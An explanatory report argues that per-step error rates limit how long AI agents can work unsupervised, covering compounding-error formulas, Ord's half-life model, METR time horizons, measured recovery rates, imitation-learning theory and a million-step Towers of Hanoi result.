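# Per-step reliability as the bottleneck on autonomous AI agents

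## The argument and the terms it uses

An AI agent carries out many steps of a task without a person checking each one. It opens files, runs programs and uses the results to choose its next action. Per-step reliability is the chance that the agent gets any single step right. If a task has many steps and every one has to be right, an agent that seldom errs can still fail most of the time. Some people conclude that these small errors are the main obstacle to long unsupervised work. They also make the more contested claim that making AI products more dependable for ordinary users mostly speeds up autonomous agents, and AI in general, whatever the developers intended.

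A company's billing software might store times without a time zone, so that invoices issued near midnight carry the wrong date. Fixing this means reproducing the fault, finding every place where the program reads or writes a time, changing each one, converting the old records and rerunning the tests, perhaps two hundred steps in all. A programmer who does this with an AI assistant reads each proposed change before accepting it. If one step in a hundred is wrong, the programmer corrects about two mistakes and finishes the job. If the programmer instead leaves the same model to do the job alone, it might assume at step 40 that a function returns local time when it returns Greenwich time, and the next 160 steps would build on that mistake. If nothing catches such mistakes, an agent with an error rate of one in a hundred has about a 13% chance of completing all two hundred steps correctly.

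The same product can be used as an assistant or as an agent. Claude Code, a coding tool from the AI company Anthropic, can ask the user's permission before it acts or run for hours on its own. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of the permission requests, and the company suspects that much of this review is habit. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* summarises an earlier usage study in which experienced users tended to switch to automatic approval but also interrupted more often when something looked odd. The difference between an assistant and an agent therefore depends partly on what the user does. In this report, an assistant is a product whose user reads and checks the output as the work goes on, so a product whose user clicks "approve" without reading counts as an agent.

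### Steps, horizons and hazards

A step is one unit of an agent's work, such as a tool call, an edit or an inference, though the definition varies by study. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use a deliberately simple step, in which the model looks up a number in a list and adds it to a running total. Step accuracy, written p, is the chance that a single step is right, and the step error rate is 1 − p. The paper scores a step as right if it correctly updates the previous result, even if that result was already wrong. An agent can therefore have high step accuracy in the second half of a task even if errors in the first half have already ruined the outcome.

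Task length, n, is the number of dependent steps a task needs, where "dependent" means that later steps use the results of earlier ones. An agent's horizon at a given reliability is the longest task it completes with that probability. The horizon depends heavily on the probability chosen. An agent with 99% step accuracy that never repairs a mistake has a 50% horizon of about 69 steps and a 99% horizon of one step.

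METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures task length differently, by how long a human expert takes, and calls its version of the horizon the time horizon. An agent with a two-hour time horizon has an even chance of succeeding at tasks that take the expert two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that this does not mean the agent can work alone for two hours. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than the person.

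The hazard rate is the chance of failing at the next moment or step, given no failure so far. If it stays constant, an agent has a half-life, much as a radioactive atom does. The philosopher Toby Ord uses this to explain why an agent that can do one day's work cannot simply do two, because a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work means a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that the hazard rate is roughly constant on METR's tasks. He now thinks it probably falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that one cannot infer a falling hazard rate within a task from curves of success against task length, because differences in difficulty between tasks can produce the same curve.

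Recovery means noticing an error and repairing it before it ruins the task. In the billing example, a test might fail at step 60 and lead the model to fix a mistake it made at step 40. A silent error is one that neither the system nor its user notices when it happens. For example, the tests pass, but customers in one time zone keep receiving misdated invoices.

### The premises

Set out in order, the argument runs:

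1. Long tasks need many dependent steps.
2. Errors accumulate over those steps, since one wrong step can spoil the whole.
3. So small gains in step accuracy greatly lengthen the tasks an agent can finish.
4. This limit on length is what keeps agents from wider use.
5. Assistants and agents run on the same models, so reliability bought for one serves the other.
6. Reliability work for assistants is therefore mainly general acceleration: faster progress or wider use of AI across the board, as opposed to gains confined to supervised use.

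Each of these can fail separately. Some long jobs are only collections of short ones. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could easily work on them in parallel. In jobs of that kind, a mistake in one problem does not affect the rest. METR's example of a truly long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what has already failed. Even when steps depend on one another, errors need not accumulate if the agent finds and repairs them. And the calculation of task length from per-step accuracy could be correct, but the last gains in accuracy could cost more than they are worth.

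The claim about wider use is an empirical claim about customers, and it could be false even if the mathematics were correct. A firm might keep a person in the loop because of security or legal liability, even after errors had become rare. Improvements made for assistants also won't necessarily help agents, even if both use the same model. An assistant's user may want shorter answers and a plain "I don't know", and neither helps an agent much when it is working alone on a codebase. Even if the whole argument is correct, the resulting acceleration could be small compared with what AI companies would have achieved anyway.

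Someone can accept that step errors limit autonomy and still deny that work on assistants mainly speeds up AI. It is harder to reject the first claim and accept the second, because if step errors don't limit autonomy much, reducing them would do little to increase it.

### From missile parts to AI agents

Engineers met the accumulation problem in hardware during the Second World War. Høyland and Rausand (1994), in *A brief history of reliability*, describe products with many parts that often did not work although each part was good. The first ten of Germany's V-1 missiles all failed, despite careful attention to components; they blew up on the launching pad or came down short, in the English Channel. Robert Lusser, a mathematician, worked out why. If a system functions only when every component functions, its reliability is the product of the components' reliabilities, so a hundred parts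 that each work 99% of the time make a machine that works about 37% of the time. (Høyland and Rausand have Lusser arriving as a consultant. The *Reliability Engineering Handbook, Volume 1* has Lusser working in the V-1 test programme itself.)

The law holds only under special assumptions, chiefly that the parts fail independently. American manufacturers responded with better materials and parts, which raised the reliability of the whole. The other classic remedy is maintenance, but Høyland and Rausand note that it cannot make up for poor reliability in oil and gas equipment on the floor of the North Sea. The counterparts of these remedies for AI agents are raising the accuracy of each step and getting better at repairing errors.

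In language models the worry goes back at least to 2015. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, trace it to work by Samy Bengio and colleagues on "exposure bias": a model learns to continue correct text, but in use it has to continue its own text, mistakes included. The version that became famous came from Yann LeCun, an AI researcher at New York University and Meta, at a debate on 24 March 2023, the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness' *Do Language Models Need Sensory Grounding for Meaning and Understanding?*

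LeCun's argument concerned autoregressive language models, which produce text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, choosing each based on the ones before it. Suppose each token has a probability e of leaving the set of correct answers. Then an answer of n tokens is right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. LeCun concluded in the slides for a Harvard lecture a year later, *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), that such models "are doomed" and cannot be fixed without a major redesign. LeCun acknowledged that training can make e smaller, but argued in posts about the NYU slides that this only delays the divergence. A Japanese notebook page titled *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* ("Autoregressive LLMs always err") preserves those posts. In May 2023, LeCun also predicted that such models would have a very short shelf life, according to *Summary of Yann LeCun's talk at Northeastern*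 (2023).

Critics quickly objected to the argument's assumptions. In the discussion under an online essay, *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, one commenter pointed out that a model reasoning in writing can put down a wrong answer and then correct it, so the probability of error can fall as well as rise along the way. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and lists its assumptions: the error probability is the same at every position, errors are independent, and no error can be undone. A later version of LeCun's slide, which PPC Land reported in 2025, has the words "assuming independence of errors" beside the formula.

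Arbuzov and colleagues add that some tokens matter more than others. They cite measurements in which only about 5 to 10% of tokens depend on distant context, and suggest that those tokens determine whether a long text is correct. Their paper synthesizes other people's results, and no single benchmark has yet measured all the quantities in their model together. If they are right, long prose is much less likely to go wrong than LeCun's formula implies. It's less clear that the same is true of long agent tasks, because a good share of an agent's steps are decisions about which file to change or which command to run, whereas most of the tokens in a paragraph are grammatical filler.

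In 2025 the argument shifted from the words a model generates to the actions an agent takes. At a Google event in March, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that a 1% error rate over a plan of 5,000 steps "compounds like compound interest", until the chance of a correct result is no better than random (Computer Weekly, *DeepMind founder warns of compounding AI agent errors*). Taken literally, his figures give a result far worse than random, since the chance of 5,000 clean steps with no repairs is less than one in a billion billion. Hassabis was talking about the difficulty of combining planning with models of the real world, but Fortune (2025) used the remark the same week to explain why business customers found agents unreliable.

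TechSpot's *Software engineer on the real state of AI agents* reports an engineer named Kanwat's view that even 99% accuracy per step gives only about 82% success over 20 steps. Kanwat's remedy was to limit chains to three to five steps that someone can verify, with rollback points and human confirmation.

Sinha and colleagues then drew nearly the opposite conclusion from LeCun's assumptions. In summarizing LeCun's case, the *Contra LeCun* essay says that halving the error rate "merely doubles" the length of text a model can keep coherent. Sinha and colleagues argue that, by the same relation, cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.5% to 0.25% doubles the feasible task length each time, even though the improvement barely shows on a test of single questions. They suggest that task length may track economic value better than scores on short questions do, and that continued investment in larger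 models might therefore be worthwhile, whereas LeCun had used the formula to argue for abandoning these models.

### Three meanings of "reliability"

Ordinary users also say they want reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people in which unreliability was the most frequent concern about AI. That category included invented facts, inaccuracies and the burden of checking everything. These are different problems, and the argument can go wrong if a fix for one is treated as a fix for all.

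The plainest meaning of reliability is average accuracy, the share of tasks or steps that come out right. Because step accuracy is an average, it doesn't show how errors are distributed. A figure of 99% might mean that every step carries a 1% risk of error, or that a model handles nearly everything perfectly but always gets daylight-saving changes wrong. The compounding formula describes the first case. In the second, the model could finish a task of any length that avoids daylight-saving changes, but would fail any task that includes one, however many times it was rerun.

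An agent is consistent if repeated runs of the same task end the same way. Rabanser and colleagues score each task as (2q − 1)², where q is the share of runs that succeed, and average over tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always or never solves it, and 0 if the agent solves it half the time. Two agents with the same 60% success rate can therefore differ in consistency. One that solves the same 60 of 100 tasks on every run scores 1, while one that has a 60% chance on each task scores 0.04. Real agents fall between these extremes. METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed another third, and solved the rest only some of the time.

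Reliability can also mean that a system signals when it is likely to be wrong. Part of this is calibration, the agreement between how confident a system says it is and how often it is right. If it is well calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. But a system that reports 60% confidence on every task and succeeds on 60% of them is perfectly calibrated, and its user still can't tell which results to check. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also measure discrimination, which is whether confidence is higher on successes than on failures.

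Better warnings can help an assistant's user a great deal without making any step more accurate. If the model in the billing example marked twelve of its two hundred changes as doubtful, and the marks were reliable, the programmer could read those twelve closely and skim the rest. When the programmer has gone home, the same marks help only if the agent can act on them, such as by running another test, trying a different approach, or waiting until morning.

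## The case that small gains in step accuracy greatly lengthen unsupervised work

The argument's third premise, that small gains in step accuracy greatly lengthen the tasks an agent can finish, follows from a short calculation. Like a machine that needs all its parts to work, an agent that has to get all n steps right succeeds with probability pⁿ, where p is its step accuracy. To find its horizon at some chosen reliability s, set pⁿ equal to s and take logarithms of both sides, which gives n × ln(p) = ln(s). Dividing by ln(p) leaves:

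horizon = ln(s) / ln(p)

Sinha and colleagues state this result as Proposition 1 of their paper. For four levels of step accuracy, the table gives the resulting horizons in steps, rounded to the nearest step or to three significant figures.

| Step accuracy | Errors | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 90% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 in 10 | 7 | 2 | 1 | none |
| 99% | 1 in 100 | 69 | 22 | 10 | 1 |
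| 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 | 693 | 223 | 105 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 1 in 10,000 | 6,930 | 2,230 | 1,050 | 100 |

Each extra nine of per-step accuracy, such as the move from 99% to 99.9%, lets an agent complete tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success. Requiring a higher chance of success shortens those tasks just as quickly. An agent that errs once in 10,000 steps has an even chance of finishing a task of about 6,930 steps, but a user who wants to be 99% sure of success can give it a task of only about 100 steps. An agent with 90% accuracy can't meet that 99% requirement even on a one-step task.

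In the billing example, the horizon determines how often the programmer has to review the work. Suppose the programmer wants a 90% chance that each unsupervised stretch contains no mistakes. At 99% accuracy, a stretch can last about 10 steps, so the 200-step job needs about twenty reviews. At 99.9% accuracy, the job needs about two.

Sinha and colleagues assume, much as LeCun does, that step accuracy is constant, steps are independent, and the agent never corrects itself. They offer the calculation as an illustration, and in their own experiments they found that accuracy does not stay constant.

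An earlier version of the paper did not mention whether errors at different steps are independent, which greatly affects how many jobs an agent completes. An agent that errs on 2% of steps in half of its jobs and never errs in the other half has an average step accuracy of 99%. It completes about 51% of 200-step jobs, whereas the formula gives 13%. Errors that cluster in certain jobs ruin fewer jobs than the same number of errors spread evenly, because a second error does no further harm to a job that has already failed.

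The formula is also too pessimistic for any agent that repairs some of its mistakes. It treats the number of steps as fixed by the task, though that number partly depends on the agent. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that in real agent work both the number of actions and the accuracy of each can vary with the plan. If an agent on the billing job wrote one script to replace forty separate edits, the job would shrink from 200 steps to 161, and the chance of a run without errors would rise from 13% to about 20% with no gain in step accuracy. A more capable model might therefore finish longer jobs by planning better, and someone looking only at the results could mistake this for fewer errors per step.

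### What grows exponentially and what does not

The horizon grows hyperbolically with step accuracy, although people often describe the relation as exponential. In the abstract of their paper at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, Sinha and colleagues write that step accuracy compounds into "exponential improvements" in task length, but in the body they use the more accurate word, "hyperbolically". When errors are rare, ln(p) is very nearly −(1 − p), so the 50% horizon is about 0.69 divided by the error rate. Halving the error rate therefore only doubles the horizon.

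The growth looks even steeper when plotted against accuracy. Raising accuracy from 90% to 95% adds about seven steps to the 50% horizon, while raising it from 99% to 99.9%, a much smaller change, adds more than 600. Sinha and colleagues show that the benefit of a fixed gain in accuracy grows with the inverse square of the error rate. A gain of 0.01 percentage points adds less than one step at 99% accuracy and about 77 steps at 99.9%.

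They also point to sharp growth in the horizon once accuracy passes 80%. The formula has no threshold at 80% or at any other accuracy. Going from 80% to 90% halves the errors and roughly doubles the horizon, from 3 steps to nearly 7, and going from 99.8% to 99.9% does the same, from about 346 steps to 693. The curve bends upwards because each equal gain in accuracy removes a larger share of the remaining errors.

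The phrase "a small gain in accuracy" is slightly misleading. Moving from 99% to 99.9% raises accuracy by less than one percentage point, but it requires eliminating nine in every ten errors. The premise would sound less surprising if it were stated as the mathematically equivalent "cutting errors tenfold lets an agent work ten times as long".

Something exponential does happen when the length of the task stays fixed. The chance of success on a task of n steps is roughly e raised to the power −n(1 − p), so each halving of the error rate replaces the success rate with its square root. For the 200-step billing job the results are:

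| Step error rate | Chance of completing all 200 steps |
|---|---|
| 2% | 2% |
| 1% | 13% |
| 0.5% | 37% |
| 0.25% | 61% |
| 0.1% | 82% |

A company with jobs of about this size would find agents useless at the error rate at the top of the table and quite useful at the one at the bottom. Errors fall only twentyfold between the two, but the success rate rises more than fortyfold, with most of the rise in the middle of the table. After that, the success rate can barely improve, and further cuts in errors make longer jobs feasible instead. A steady fall in errors can therefore look like a sudden breakthrough to one customer and like no progress to another whose jobs are ten times as long.

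### A half-life for AI agents

Applying the formula requires knowing what counts as a step and how often agents get one wrong. Ord's 2025 half-life model avoids both requirements by using METR's measure of task length, which is the time a person would need to do the task. METR had tested AI agents on 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, general reasoning and machine learning. If the hazard rate is constant for each minute of human work, an agent's half-life equals its 50% time horizon.

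The best model in METR's data at the time, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a half-life of 59 minutes. This corresponds to a failure risk of about 1.2% for each minute a task would take a human. Under Ord's model, Claude should succeed on about a quarter of tasks that take a human two hours and an eighth of those that take three.

The model also predicts the horizons at higher reliability. The 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, because an agent with an 80% chance of completing each of three stretches has a 0.8³, or about 51%, chance of completing all three. The formula for steps implies that the horizon at probability p is ln(p)/ln(q) times the horizon at probability q. The 90% horizon is therefore about a seventh of the 50% horizon and the 99% horizon about a seventieth, and each further nine divides the horizon by about ten. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the predicted horizons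 are about 19 minutes at 80%, 9 minutes at 90% and 51 seconds at 99%. METR estimated the 80% horizon at 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data.

Ord took the fit as a clue to why agents fail on long tasks. If a long task is a chain of subtasks, each with an independent chance of failure, and failing any one of them fails the whole task, then the chance of success falls exponentially with length. The subtasks need not be equal in length. A one-hour task could be six ten-minute subtasks, or one of twenty minutes and forty of one minute, and the chance of success would be the same as long as the risk per minute was the same. The fit also suggested to Ord that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

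Ord inferred this from the shape of a curve and did not examine where in a task the agents went wrong. METR had fitted a log-logistic curve to the same data, and Ord's exponential curve fitted about as well overall, better for some models and worse for others. Ord preferred the exponential because it is simpler, with one adjustable number instead of two. Simplicity is a reasonable basis for choosing a starting assumption, but it only weakly supports the explanation about subtasks.

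The human results did not fit a constant risk of failure per minute. People succeeded on about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. At a constant risk, they would have succeeded on about 6% of twelve-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier failures. Another explanation Ord gives is that METR's curve combined people of different abilities. Even if each person has a constant risk, the combined success rate falls more slowly than any single exponential, because stronger people account for more of the successes as tasks get longer.

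Zhao points out that differences in difficulty between tasks can bend the curve in the same way. This weakens one kind of evidence against the subtask explanation, but it also means that such curves can't do much to confirm it. The tasks were also unusual in that a program could score every one of them, no other agents took part, and resource limits were loose. Ord described the evidence as "merely suggestive" and called for tests on other tasks.

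Ord argued in 2025 that cutting the hazard rate by some factor at every moment lengthens every horizon by the same factor, whatever the shape of the curve. That is true for a constant hazard but not in general, and Ord later concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the hazard changes during a task. An agent reaches its 50% horizon when the risks it has run add up to about 0.69. If every risk is halved, it can continue until the original risks would have added up to twice that. If risk falls as the task goes on, the second 0.69 takes longer to accumulate than the first, so the horizon more than doubles. If risk rises, the horizon less than doubles. If the apparent fall only reflects a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant risk, halving the risk on every task exactly doubles the horizon. The case for small gains therefore does not depend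 on a constant hazard, and a hazard that truly falls within each task would strengthen it.

Ord's model also offers an explanation for why METR's 50% and 80% time horizons had been doubling at almost the same pace, every 212 and 213 days respectively. If the hazard rate is constant within a task and halves about every seven months as new models are released, both horizons should double about every seven months and the ratio between them should stay the same.

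### What short tests can hide

Sinha and colleagues suggest that task length may track economic value, because employers often pay people for their time. They accept that larger models bring diminishing returns on a single step, but economic value could still grow fast while scores on short questions barely rise.

They illustrate this with METR's finding that the 50% horizon doubles every seven months. An agent whose horizon is one step has a step accuracy of 50%. To double its horizon to two steps, it needs about 71%, a gain of 21 percentage points, which is easy to measure. The seventh doubling, from 64 steps to 128, takes only half a point, from 98.9% to 99.5%. The tenth, from 512 steps to 1,024, takes less than a tenth of a point, or about a third of one question on a 500-question test.

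The calculation shows that scores can flatten while horizons grow quickly. But its step accuracy figures are derived from METR's horizons by assuming the formula holds, so they are not evidence that step accuracy rose in this way. A flat score is also compatible with no progress. A model that gets two questions out of 500 wrong may have reached its limit, or its true error rate may still be falling while two questions with faulty answer keys keep its score flat. Testing models on long tasks is necessary to distinguish these cases.

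The link between length and value also holds only if the steps depend on one another. *Embracing Risk*, a chapter of Google's handbook on running large online services, gives an example of what reliability is worth without that dependence. A service earns $1 million from requests of equal value, and raising the share that succeed from 99.9% to 99.99% brings in an extra $900. The improvement is worth making only if it costs less than that.

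Suppose instead that the $1 million comes from a thousand jobs that pay $1,000 each, and that each job is a chain of 1,000 steps with no pay for partial success. At 99.9% step accuracy about 37% of the jobs succeed, and at 99.99% about 90% do, so the same tenfold cut in errors is now worth about $537,000. Almost all of that gain comes from assuming that one mistake makes the whole job worthless. Few real jobs lose all their value to one mistake, and few consist of wholly separate requests, so for most work the value of an extra nine lies somewhere in the wide range between the two figures.

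A buyer can also reduce a job's cost by splitting it into parts and checking each one. When checking is quick, a long horizon is worth less than the formula suggests, because an agent with a short horizon does nearly as well with frequent checks. A long horizon is worth most when a person would need hours to understand the work before checking it.

### What another nine costs

This mathematics doesn't cover what it takes to remove nine errors out of ten. Practitioners disagree about that, and how soon agents can do long unsupervised work depends on the answer.

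In the October 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Patel asked why self-driving cars had taken so long. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, called it "a march of nines". He said a demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first nine, and each further nine takes the same amount of work. After a nearly perfect ride in a Waymo self-driving car in about 2014, Karpathy had thought the technology was very close. He roughly recalled that the team got through two or three nines in his five years at Tesla, with more still to go. In another 2025 interview, Patel recalled the AI researcher Sholto Douglas saying the year before that AI agents also lacked "extra nines of reliability".

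Karpathy meant the constant amount of work per nine as a reason for patience, but combined with the formula, it is very good news for anyone who wants longer horizons. If each nine takes the same work and makes the horizon ten times as long, the horizon grows exponentially with the work. Two or three nines in five years would make it 100 to 1,000 times as long.

Ord's model implies about the same pace for AI agents. Ord calculated that if the horizon doubles every seven months, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about four years after the 50% horizon does, and each further nine takes two more years. That is two and a half nines in five years. The agreement with Karpathy's figure is probably a coincidence, since driving and programming are different problems, but a "march of nines" and a steep exponential trend can describe the same rate of progress. According to Wiblin in *What the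 hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, METR's horizon has doubled about every four months since mid-2024. If Ord's model held at that pace, each further nine would take about thirteen months.

Google's engineers give a much less encouraging figure. They write that an incremental improvement in reliability may cost a hundred times as much as the one before, partly because it needs spare machines and partly because it takes people away from building new features. If each nine cost a hundred times as much as the last, spending a hundred times as much would make the horizon only ten times as long. The compounding argument implies increasing returns only if each nine costs less than ten times as much as the last. At exactly ten times, the horizon grows in proportion to spending, and beyond that returns diminish even if progress is measured by task length.

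Neither figure comes from measurements of AI agents. Google's figure is about online services, which already fail very rarely and become more reliable largely through duplicate equipment. Karpathy's is about self-driving cars, and Patel objected that much of the time spent on them went into basic perception and common sense, which language models now provide from the start. Karpathy was not sure how much of this the models provide and thought they still had many gaps.

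Google also observes that a person using a phone that works 99% of the time can't tell whether the service behind it is 99.99% or 99.999% reliable. Agents have a similar limit because they depend on things outside the model, such as the tools they run and the instructions they receive. Suppose these cause one step in 200 to fail. Cutting the model's own error rate from 1% to 0.1% would then lengthen the 50% horizon from 46 steps to 115, a factor of 2.5 rather than the 10 given by the simple formula. Each further tenfold cut in the model's error rate would add less, and the horizon could never pass about 138 steps without better tools or instructions.

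Karpathy's view of coding agents changed within months of the October interview. In a post that Willison (2026) quoted in February, Karpathy wrote that they "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", and could now get through long tasks. Wiblin's explanation is that as models improved, the chance of a mistake on any single step fell low enough that handing over a well-specified task became faster than doing it oneself. This fits the formula, which predicts that a steady fall in errors produces a rapid rise in success on jobs of a fixed length. However, Wiblin does not cite measurements of step accuracy, and programmers would have had the same experience if models had instead become better at planning or repairing their mistakes.

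The change also took place fairly low on the scale of nines. Delegating a programming task can save time even if the agent fails fairly often, as long as the programmer can spot a failure quickly and start again. In the October interview, Karpathy had put production software in a different class, closer to driving, because a single mistake there can expose the personal data of millions of people. For that kind of work, the relevant column of the table is the 99% horizon or something stricter. To succeed 99% of the time on tasks of the length it now finishes half the time, an agent needs roughly two more nines of step accuracy.

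## The case that repairing errors matters more than avoiding them

So far the calculation has let a single wrong step ruin the whole task. People make mistakes all day and still finish long jobs, because they notice most of them and put them right. Adding this to the formula takes one more number, r, the share of errors that the agent catches and repairs before they spoil the result. A step now ruins the task only if it is wrong and the repair never comes, so the effective error rate per step is:

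(1 − p)(1 − r)

At 99% step accuracy, repairing nine errors in ten cuts the effective error rate to 0.1% and lengthens the 50% horizon from 69 steps to about 693, just as raising step accuracy to 99.9% would. Raising the repair rate r from 0.9 to 0.95 then doubles the horizon to about 1,386 steps, with no change in step accuracy. The chance of finishing the 200-step billing job correctly is 13% without repairs, 82% at r = 0.9 and 90% at r = 0.95.

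The case for focusing on repair is that it may be easier to improve. Halving the share of errors that escape repair helps exactly as much as halving the number of errors. But halving a model's error rate may take a new model, while catching half of the errors it now misses may take only a set of tests that runs in a few seconds.

The formula leaves out the extra steps that repairs take and the chance that a repair introduces a new fault, but both are small when errors are rare. Using one value of r for every kind of error is a more serious simplification. Suppose 5% of an agent's errors are misread time zones, which neither the agent nor any test catches. Even if the agent repairs every other error, r cannot exceed 0.95 and the horizon cannot exceed about 1,386 steps until the agent misreads fewer time zones or someone writes a test that catches them.

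Measured recovery rates are well below 90%. *When to Intervene?* (2026) reports that agents operating a desktop computer in the OSWorld benchmark recovered from 659 of 1,202 errors (55%) without help. On web tasks, they recovered from 66 of 201 (33%). If every unrecovered error ruined its task, these rates would lengthen the horizon by factors of about 2.2 and 1.5. Half of the recoveries took no more than two steps on the desktop and three on the web, though the slowest took 78. Recovery rates also varied by model, from 44% to 64% on tasks where all three tested models made errors.

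Small models are worse at repairing errors. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports a recovery rate of 19% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on tasks with long exchanges and many tool calls. The model corrected all of its errors in only 14% of the runs that contained any.

These figures depend on someone deciding which step was wrong, and people often disagree about that. In a pilot described in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), raters read 18 pieces of reasoning by language models. Pairs of raters agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was correct, but only 43% of the time on exactly where the first error was. A recovery rate also counts a mistyped search term the same as a wrong assumption about the whole task. If agents mostly repair the trivial errors, the r that matters for the horizon is lower than the measured r.

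### Whether a few steps carry most of the risk

Checking would be much cheaper if most steps hardly needed it. Arbuzov and colleagues' claim that some tokens matter more than others leads to a formula with two error rates. If k of the n tokens in a text are key tokens, whose correctness depends on distant context or outside knowledge, then:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here e_key is the error rate on key tokens and e_non is the much lower rate on the rest. Arbuzov and colleagues argue that e_non approaches zero as context builds up, so k determines how quickly reliability falls with length. If k grows with the logarithm of n, reliability falls as a power of n, which is far slower than exponential decay. If k has a maximum, reliability stops falling once k reaches it.

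The chance of getting a whole text right depends heavily on how the number of key tokens grows with length. Suppose a text has 10,000 tokens, with a 1% error rate on key tokens and none on the others. If 9% of the tokens are key, the whole text is right about once in 8,500 attempts. If the number of key tokens is the square root of the length, there are 100 of them and the text is right 37% of the time. If the number is capped at 50, the text is right 61% of the time, as would be a text of a million tokens.

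Slow growth in k is an assumption. Arbuzov and colleagues "hypothesize" it because even a book-length argument needs only a limited number of critical decisions, and they leave measuring k at different lengths to future work. The most direct measurement they cite puts key tokens at about 9% of natural text. If that share is fixed, k doubles whenever the length of the text doubles. The curve is then still exponential, and the horizon is only about eleven times as long as LeCun's formula implies. They also cite a method that compresses a model's context by 99% with little loss of accuracy, but the remaining 1% is also a fixed share, so it doesn't show that k grows slowly.

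Even the 9% figure depends on how much a token must rely on distant text to count as key. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) reports that when the available context doubled, more than 40% of tokens became easier to predict in almost every setting, while some others became harder. This suggests that importance varies by degree, with no clean boundary between key tokens and filler. It does not refute the 9% figure, because a token can gain a little from distant text without depending on it.

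For agents, the useful part of the idea is that some steps matter more than others. *CARL* (2025) divides a search agent's work into choosing keywords, opening pages, reading them and answering, and argues that training should not weight every step equally. In the billing job, the decision about which time zone the old records use affects everything after it, while renaming a variable affects almost nothing. A programmer who knows this can check the first carefully and skip the second. But the number of important decisions probably grows with the size of the program, because each new part that handles times adds another chance of error.

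### An older result from robots and racing games

Researchers in imitation learning worked on recovering from errors long before language models could act as agents. In this field, a program learns from recordings of a human expert to predict what the expert would do in each situation. The recordings cover only situations that the expert got into. A good driver rarely strays to the edge of the road, so a program trained on that driver has few examples of how to get back from it. One small mistake can take the program into an unfamiliar situation, where it makes more mistakes.

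*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the total loss from such mistakes can grow with the square of the task's length. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple derivation. If a program errs with probability ε at each step and never recovers from its first error, then a first error at step t of an H-step task wastes the remaining H − t + 1 steps. Averaging over when the first error occurs gives an expected loss of at most H²ε. With an error rate of one in 1,000, a 200-step task loses about 19 steps on average and a 400-step task about 71, nearly four times as many.

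If errors can be repaired quickly, their total cost need not grow with the square of the task's length. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proves that a program with error rate ε in the situations it actually gets into has an extra cost of at most uTε over T steps. Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert the program imitates takes over straight afterwards. If the expert can always get back on course within a few steps, u is a small constant and the bound grows only in proportion to T. If even the expert can't recover, u can be as large as T, and the bound then grows with T².

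DAgger is a training method designed to keep a program's error rate low in the situations it reaches after making mistakes. The program first learns from recordings of an expert. It then performs the task itself, the expert labels each situation it reached with the right action, and the program retrains on the old and new examples together. After several rounds, the training data include the program's typical mistakes and how to recover from them. DAgger beat earlier methods in a 3D racing game and in Super Mario Bros.

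Later work narrowed this lesson. Rajaraman and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, the gap between the program's performance and the expert's grows with the square of the task's length even if the program can consult the expert as it goes. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) found in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that plain copying can do better when it is trained with the logarithmic loss, which language models also use. The gap then grows only in proportion to length, provided that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation and the program uses one set of learned parameters for all steps. Under those conditions, consulting the expert guarantees no further improvement. Training on recovery is therefore one way to avoid quadratic growth, but it isn't always necessary.

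These results concern accumulated error, such as the number of steps spent off the road, while the horizon concerns the chance that a task succeeds. They are still relevant to agents because they show that one mistake can make the next more likely, which a constant error rate leaves out. Experiments in which language models keep making errors after a first one also suggest this. The results also show that r depends partly on the task, since an agent can only learn to recover where recovery is possible.

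### A million steps without a mistake

Repair can also happen before a mistake takes effect. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that checks every step by repetition. The researchers tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. Cognizant, where most of the researchers work, reports in its summary *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) that leading models working alone had failed completely beyond about eight disks, which take 255 moves. MAKER solved the puzzle with 20 disks, getting all 1,048,575 moves right.

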